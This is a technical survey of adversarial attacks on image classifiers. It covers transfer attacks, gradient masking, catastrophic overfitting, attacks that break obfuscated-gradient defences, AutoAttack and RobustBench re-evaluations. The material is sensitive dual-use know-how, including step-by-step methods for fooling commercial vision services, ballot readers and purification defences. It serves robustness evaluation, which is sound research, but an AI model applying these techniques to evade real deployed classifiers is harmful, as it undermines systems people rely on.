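In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested several rules from laboratory studies on image services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They used 180 combinations of substitute model, training data and attack, and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks. The rule that simpler substitutes work better did not hold, because a network of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. This counts against the rule of thumb more than against the theory of Demontis and colleagues, who measured complexity by gradients and the steadiness of the loss, whereas Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers and weights. No design was consistently the best substitute, although earlier work had favoured the VGG family.

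They also found that the ℓ2 length of a change predicted success much better than its ℓ∞ size. One would expect this from the alignment formula, because for a given angle the rise in loss is proportional to the ℓ2 length.

Some pairs of models share almost no weaknesses. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight models from the voting domain on each other's adversarial examples and found a transfer rate of only 0.6% for one pair. The examples were made with an attack other than FGSM or PGD.

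### Why many steps fit the substitute too closely

PGD beats FGSM on the model it attacks, but often does worse on other models. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled the substitute model 99.6% of the time and a VGG network 36.5% of the time, while FGSM fooled them 49.2% and 54.6% of the time. Mao and colleagues found that single-step attacks also transferred better to the commercial services.

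Fitting an adversarial image to a substitute model over many steps resembles overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. The image follows bends in the loss surface that only the substitute has, and it can end up on a peak that the target doesn't share. FGSM takes a single step, so the image has less opportunity to fit such details.

One way to picture the remedies is to split the substitute's gradient into a part shared with the target and a part specific to the substitute. If the second part varies from one measurement to the next, averaging several gradients will shrink it and leave the shared part intact. The remedies differ mainly in what they average over.

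Momentum averages over steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the method, MI-FGSM. The attacker chooses a number of steps T and a step size α = ε/T, starts with x₀ = x and m₀ = 0, and repeats:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Here ∇L(xₜ) is the substitute's input gradient at the current image, m is a running total of past gradients, and Clip returns the image to the allowed region. The decay factor μ sets how much weight old gradients keep. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past step counts equally. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops a single very large gradient from outweighing the others.

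Suppose that, after this division, the entries for one pixel over three steps are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.003. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up, for a net movement of one step up. With μ = 1 the running totals are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.006, so momentum moves the pixel up three times. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may be peculiar to the substitute, doesn't change the pixel's direction. Momentum can also carry the image past a low local maximum of the loss where I-FGSM would stop.

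Other methods change where the attacker measures the gradient. Nesterov's variant measures it a little further ahead, at xₜ + α · μ · mₜ. Variance tuning adds a correction equal to the average gradient at nearby points minus the gradient at the current point. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the two current-point terms cancel, so the attacker uses the average over the nearby points.

Some attacks transform the image before each gradient calculation, for example by randomly resizing and padding it, as in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). The attack then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on how one network responds to one arrangement of pixels.

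A transfer attack should also continue after the substitute misclassifies the image. The PGD procedure described earlier stops at the first error, which leaves the image just past the substitute's decision boundary and perhaps short of the target's. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute's confidence in a wrong class as high as possible.

All of these methods still rely on one model, and some of its peculiarities will be the same at every step and in every version of the image. Only other models can average these out, so an attacker with several substitutes can add up their losses or scores and attack them together. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) proves a result modelled on the bias-variance decomposition, a standard way of splitting a model's prediction error. It divides the shortfall in transfer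 into a term for how strongly the substitutes can be attacked together and a term for how diverse they are. The best group does well on both, but there is a trade-off between them.

In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacking several similar networks worked only slightly better than attacking one. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged their predictions. The averaged model's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples made against just one.

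## When do gradient attacks report robustness that is not there?

An attacker with white-box access can also use a substitute model, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. When it does, the cause is usually gradient masking, in which the target's gradients don't point to adversarial examples even though such examples exist.

Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant can make a gradient attack overstate the classifier's robustness. Suppose the correct label scores one point above the best wrong label, and the developer multiplies all the scores by 200. The labels keep the same order for every possible image, so true robust accuracy doesn't change. But the lead is now 200 points, so the probability of the wrong label is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most models use. As with the overconfident models described earlier,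 the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and PGD stays at its starting point, so accuracy under PGD goes up.

Gradient masking is harder to spot in real cases. Developers have masked gradients accidentally, mainly by training on FGSM examples, and deliberately, by adding components with no usable gradient.

### When the outsider does better

Papernot and colleagues found a clear case of false robustness. They trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples, generating new ones against the current network after each batch. They then attacked each network with FGSM twice, first using its own gradients and then using those of a substitute trained on its outputs. The table shows how often each network misclassified the altered digits.

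| ε in training | ε in attack | Made on target, tried on target | Made on substitute, tried on target | Made on substitute, tried on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% | 99.48% |

The first column of percentages shows the white-box test, and the next shows the transfer attack. The last column is a control, in which FGSM fooled the undefended substitute nearly every time, so the attack itself was working.

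When the target was trained at 0.15 and attacked at 0.3, it misclassified 10.12% of the digits altered with its own gradients and 38.54% of those altered with the substitute's. A tester who ran only the white-box attack would report an accuracy of about 90%, but the true robust accuracy is at most about 61%.

Training at 0.3 removed the gap between the white-box and transfer attacks. Both failed at a budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 the white-box attack did better, as it should. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training on very small changes only masks the gradients, while training on larger ones does stop the transfer attack. But FGSM takes only one step, so these results don't show whether the network trained at 0.3 would have withstood PGD, which takes several.

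The same pattern appeared with defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened probabilities from another network. Distillation shrinks the gradients around the training images, so FGSM did badly when it used the distilled network's own gradients. Adversarial examples made on the substitute, which wasn't distilled, fooled the distilled network at every level of softening tested.

A 2014 result hinted that gradient attacks can overstate robustness. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on FGSM examples, it misclassified 17.9% of the examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% of those made with the gradients of the original, undefended network. They reported the second figure as evidence that adversarial examples transfer, but it also meant that the transfer attack was slightly stronger than their white-box attack.

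### When an attack raises accuracy

The problem was much more obvious on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM. The network labelled 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 88.7% of those attacked with a budget of 8/255.

They named this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the correct label or that take many steps. They advised testers to run FGSM with the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. They also found that the 2014 network had leaked labels too, but on only 79 of 10,000 digits, too few for anyone to notice.

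*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true labels. It also finds that for small budgets, a step in the attack's direction could slightly lower the loss. If so, the network need not be inferring the true label from the perturbation. The gradient may point the wrong way, in which case label leaking is partly gradient masking.

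To avoid label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues did their main training with a different one-step attack, which moves the image toward the label the model rates least likely. The resulting network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack at 8/255, close to its 77.6% on unaltered photographs. Against a multi-step version of the same attack, a network trained this way scored 3.0%, while an undefended one scored 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues still expected such a network to be fairly safe from attackers without access to it, because the multi-step examples in their tests transferred poorly between networks.

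### A random step exposes the problem

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this expectation was wrong. They attacked the same network on 10,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The error rates include images that the network mislabels even without an attack.

| Attack on the trained network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
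| One step, the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from undefended networks | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| Two steps, the network's own gradients | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The last attack costs no more than FGSM, since it computes only one gradient. In its general form, the attacker first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, then measures the gradient at the new point x′ and spends the rest of the budget:

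x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient of the loss at x′).

Here α was half of ε, and the attack used the least likely label as before. Half of the budget therefore went to random noise, but the error rate still rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. For this network, the random step also worked better than the first step of the two-step attack, which used the same half of the budget to follow the gradient at the original photograph.

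The network's loss surface bends sharply close to each photograph, so a gradient measured there reflects a small local ripple, and a random step moves the attacker out of it. Tramèr and colleagues also ruled out a flat surface like the one defensive distillation produces, because the network's gradients were larger on average than those of a normally trained network (0.17 against 0.10).

One-step training can produce false robustness because the network's weights determine the attack as well as the answers. Training lowers the loss on FGSM examples, which it can do by making the network robust or by making FGSM produce weak examples. Tramèr and colleagues found direct evidence of weak examples. Those made on the trained network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an undefended Inception v3. If the network had only learned to resist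 the attack, its examples should have stayed about as harmful to other networks.

Their remedy was to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot affect. The highest error rate they found with transferred examples fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random step, caused about as many errors as before, because the new networks' gradients were more useful for finding adversarial examples. A defence can therefore do well on a transfer test without being robust to an attacker who has the weights.

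Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained on examples made with that step had above 90% accuracy against them but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### How the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues later got one-step training to work, at least at moderate budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they tested each network against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Plain FGSM training gave an accuracy of 0.00%. Starting each FGSM step from a random point in the allowed region raised it to 44.01%, and also lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero partway through training.

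*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within one pass, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05. After the collapse, the single gradient that FGSM uses therefore gave almost no information about the rest of the allowed region.

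Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it exposed the network to changes of every size, not just those at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD and pushing every change out to a corner. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety doesn't seem to matter. They think the random start helps because, when followed by clipping, it makes the changes shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with the random start (45.35% against 45.60%). The random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy was 0%.

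They got the same collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The comparison is close to the label-leaking idea, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the attack step already lowers the loss on a few training images, and that a penalty aimed at those images prevented the collapse.

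Testers can miss catastrophic overfitting because the network still looks normal. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the data. In a similar run, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 climbed to 86%, so that attack missed the collapse too. Using more than one step is therefore not enough to protect an attack from masking.

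Even ten-step PGD can overstate robustness. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained networks with more than twenty fast adversarial training methods under identical conditions. One method, ELLE, encourages the loss to be locally linear. Over three CIFAR-10 runs, it averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. The AutoAttack spread would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, and the bad run would be hard to spot from the ten-step PGD results. The benchmark also kept whichever version of each network scored best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which could favour versions whose gradients mislead that attack.

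However, the best one-step training methods in the benchmark reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 50.49% for the best PGD training, in less than half the training time. Researchers have achieved such results by adding noise, penalising distorted losses and adapting the step size, which are among the remedies that *SORA* (2026) reviews.

### Defences built without usable gradients

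Other defences mask gradients because of how they are built. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call these gradients obfuscated and divide them into three groups. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because part of the classifier is not differentiable, as in decision trees. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations. If each of 1,000 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, a gradient of 1 shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number.

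"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attack, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the original papers had set.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
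|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it or rebuilds it from patches, for example | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans it with an image-generating model | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training with thermometer encoding gave lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. This is probably because the encoding weakened the attack used in training.

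The attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest one that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind the defence gives no protection, because the generator can produce adversarial examples, and that the attack failed on the other 55% because the defence's search for the nearest digit is imperfect.

The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what its inventors had claimed.

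### How to attack without a good gradient

When part of a defence isn't differentiable, an attacker can approximate its gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so that 0.64 becomes 0.6. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so backpropagation returns zero and PGD doesn't move. The attacker therefore keeps the rounding when computing the label but skips it in backpropagation. If the classifier's gradient at 0.6 is positive, the attacker raises the pixel. A budget of 8/255 takes it to 0.671, which rounds to 0.7. The rounding has made the attack stronger, because the classifier now receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget.

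The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, replaces any component that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the approximation to compute the label as well worked much worse or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

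Attackers test randomised defences by averaging gradients, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The gradient of a classifier's average output is the average of its gradients, so at each step the attacker runs the defence several times with fresh randomness and follows the mean. Ten runs per step were enough to break a defence that switches off parts of the network at random. The resizing defence has 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over many of them as computationally impossible. Sampling the combinations reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

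If a defence cleans the image in a long loop, the attacker can replace the loop with a simple approximation, as attackers did with PixelDefend. The attacker can also avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the gradients are misleading an attack:

1. A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack is probably getting stuck.
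2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, as with Papernot and colleagues' network.
3. An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images. It could turn every image into the same grey square, so it should always succeed.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A much larger budget doesn't give a much higher success rate.

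These warning signs are useful because a tester can check for them without understanding the defence. For example, the thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another network. The researchers should have concluded from the lower figure that the white-box attack was failing.

A sign can also appear when nothing is wrong with the model. PGD did worse than FGSM on the phishing detector described earlier because its steps were too short to use the budget. The fifth sign is especially unreliable with FGSM-style attacks, since a single long step can overshoot. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, an undefended ImageNet network had 27.2% accuracy under a one-step attack at 4/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) makes better use of the same idea by plotting the average loss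 against the budget. The loss under FGSM rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. The paper also compares the losses that FGSM and PGD reached, which were close early in FGSM training and far apart later.

The more serious problem is a model that misleads gradient attacks but shows none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues said their list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. According to the paper that introduced this defence, it shows none of the five signs.

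They trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories with a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network without noise scored 50.94% and the network with noise scored 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 noise samples at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. Other versions of the method, and a network of a different design, gave the same result under PGD.

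The noisy network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 82.02% against 78.12%. The noise may have weakened the adversarial training, which would have raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness, even though the standard test showed a gain in both.

The counterexample is limited because Popovic and colleagues relied on the earlier paper's clean result on the five signs and didn't repeat those checks. But their main comparison doesn't depend on the checklist. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist and warn that it may still miss some cases.

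## What do AutoAttack and adaptive attacks add to PGD?

PGD can overstate robustness even on an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read voting ballots and, as a check, let the attacker change every pixel by the full range from black to white, which should be enough for an attack to succeed on every image. On a ResNet-20, a standard small network, PGD and the other multi-step attacks all failed on some images when they used the cross-entropy loss, and one of them left 16% accuracy.

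Croce and Hein attribute failures of PGD to its usual fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their AutoAttack, published in 2020, changes both and adds two attacks that use other search methods. It runs the same way on every model, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence.

### When more steps don't help

With a fixed step size, PGD often stops making progress long before it runs out of steps. Croce and Hein ran a version with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs ended no better. A test with 1,000 steps of PGD may therefore be barely stronger than one with 50.

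Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens it when progress stalls. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if either of these holds:

- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and can finish with steps of ε/64 or less. Each move also combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

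Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically, is only modestly stronger than ordinary PGD. Across 43 models attacked with cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching ordinary PGD to a margin loss lowered the average to 50.42%, a drop about five times as large as the one from the automatic step size.

### When a confident network has no gradient

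Suppose a network gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for cat, which is correct, 3 for dog and 1 for lorry. The probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Suppose also that brightening one pixel lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, each at a rate of 1. The cross-entropy gradient for that pixel is

(1 − p_cat) + p_dog = 0.133 + 0.117 = 0.25,

so PGD brightens the pixel.

Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, but the scores become 500, 300 and 100, and the gradient shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵. The computer rounds that to zero, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, so PGD doesn't move the pixel.

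Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the same method with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before the attack alone made the cross-entropy estimate of robustness much more accurate.

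### The four attacks

AutoAttack's first attack is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Its second is Auto-PGD with a loss that scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, max z_i is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is positive only if the classifier is wrong. In the cat example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. The gradient for the pixel is 0.375 in both cases.

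The top of the fraction is the margin loss, and the minus in front reverses its sign. The margin loss also avoids the problem in the example, but it grows and shrinks with the scores, so extreme scaling could in principle defeat it too. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR. It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. For a target t, the formula is

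−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The targeted form beat the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, once by more than 12 points. The untargeted formula needs at least three classes and the targeted one at least four, so neither works as written on a binary classifier.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong label, rather than raising the loss within a fixed budget. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as if it were flat, moves the image toward it, and repeats this for nine target labels.

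The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Gradient masking therefore cannot misdirect it, though it is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on models whose gradients are informative.

### Why the worst result counts

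An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because each attack fails badly on some model and nobody knows in advance which. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang (2019), and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The budget is 8/255 for the first two models in the table and 0.031, almost the same, for the other two.

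| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Inventors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

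FAB broke no images on Xiao and colleagues' model, where Square Attack broke the most. On Wang and Zhang's model, the attacks broke different images, so robust accuracy under all of them combined is more than two percentage points lower than under the best single attack.

A more recent case shows Square Attack failing instead. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack with a budget of 0.031 on a network trained on photographs of faces, with a defence meant to protect its training data. Square Attack alone left 88.8% accuracy, FAB left 16.9%, each version of Auto-PGD left 0.9%, and all four attacks together left 0%.

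### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, from recent conference papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, which could explain a small gap but not a 30-point one.

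The exception was a model whose original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation.

Most of the improvement came from the DLR loss. Used alone, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It was also the most reliable attack, always within 12 points of the best attack on each model, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best. Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for only 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST models.

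They also tested randomised defences in nine set-ups, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

### RobustBench

RobustBench turned this re-test into a permanent leaderboard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, and Croce and colleagues set three conditions for the models they accept:

- **Usable gradients.** The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This rules out models that round their inputs, for example.
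- **No randomness.** The same image must always give the same answer. Otherwise the gradients are noisy and even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **No optimisation loop.** The model may not run a search of its own while classifying, because backpropagating through one is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test yet works on all of these defences. Submitters must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. Without the model, an entry can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

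Even within the rules, AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples. On Xiao and colleagues' model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points beyond the three gradient attacks, a classic sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

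In 2026, Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, in four tracks.

| Track | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The top model in the largest track is still one from 2024. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took an adversarially trained network that already held the record and added an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The best figure in early 2021 was 66.56%. The operation could also weaken the gradients, so the 1.57-point gain is worth testing with an attack designed for this model.

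Researchers also use the RobustBench collection to test attacks. When everyone tries new attacks on the same one or two models, the attacks can become fitted to those models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Croce and colleagues found only 0.03 points between the best and second-best attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that changes only a few pixels and tests it on 13 RobustBench models.

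### Why a standard test is not enough

Leaderboard rules exclude many proposed defences, which still need testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated because each needs careful tuning to its defence.

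AutoAttack isn't always the strongest test of ordinary networks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review that includes a testing tool, describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack handles cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search.

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is a well-documented case in which passing a robustness test meant little. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's top score from that layer's scores, then each category's top score from that category's scores, and gives each category its third-highest remaining score. The network has no adversarial training,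 so matching the robustness of adversarially trained models would have been a major advance.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its inventors' code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255. After plain PGD, each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
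|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Keeping the worst result from this attack and a second one based on Auto-PGD brought the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%.

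On CIFAR-10, the transfer step caused the biggest drop. The attackers replaced CrossMax, the part of the defence that was hardest to attack, with a plain average. They then ran PGD on this substitute network and tested the resulting images on the original defence. Every technique in the table was already well known, and Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a new defence now mainly requires applying known methods thoroughly.

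They also ran a check that the inventors could have used. It replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, so an attack that misses any of these examples is too weak. The attacks in the original evaluation found only 60% of them. As evidence of robustness, the inventors had instead cited attacks aimed at "cat" that drew cat-like features on a blank image, as happens with many robust networks. This network produced those features despite having little robustness.

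The first version of the re-test was also flawed. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes grew to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which benchmarks attacks, also warns against trusting ready-made attack code without validating it.

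### Diffusion purification, 2025

Diffusion purification defences add noise to an image, use a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any adversarial change, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) took it as established that these defences withstand AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure, the best-known of them, kept 63.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with averaged gradients.

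The first doubts about AutoAttack concerned its automatic step size. *ADBM* found that PGD with averaged gradients was stronger than AutoAttack on these random defences, and suggested that randomness interferes with the step-size rule. AutoAttack's Auto-PGD component shortens its step when the loss stops rising, but a random defence can make the loss fall by chance from one step to the next.

According to Talluri's summary, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and had sampled its randomness too few times. When they corrected both errors, the defences failed, including versions that take a majority vote over several runs.

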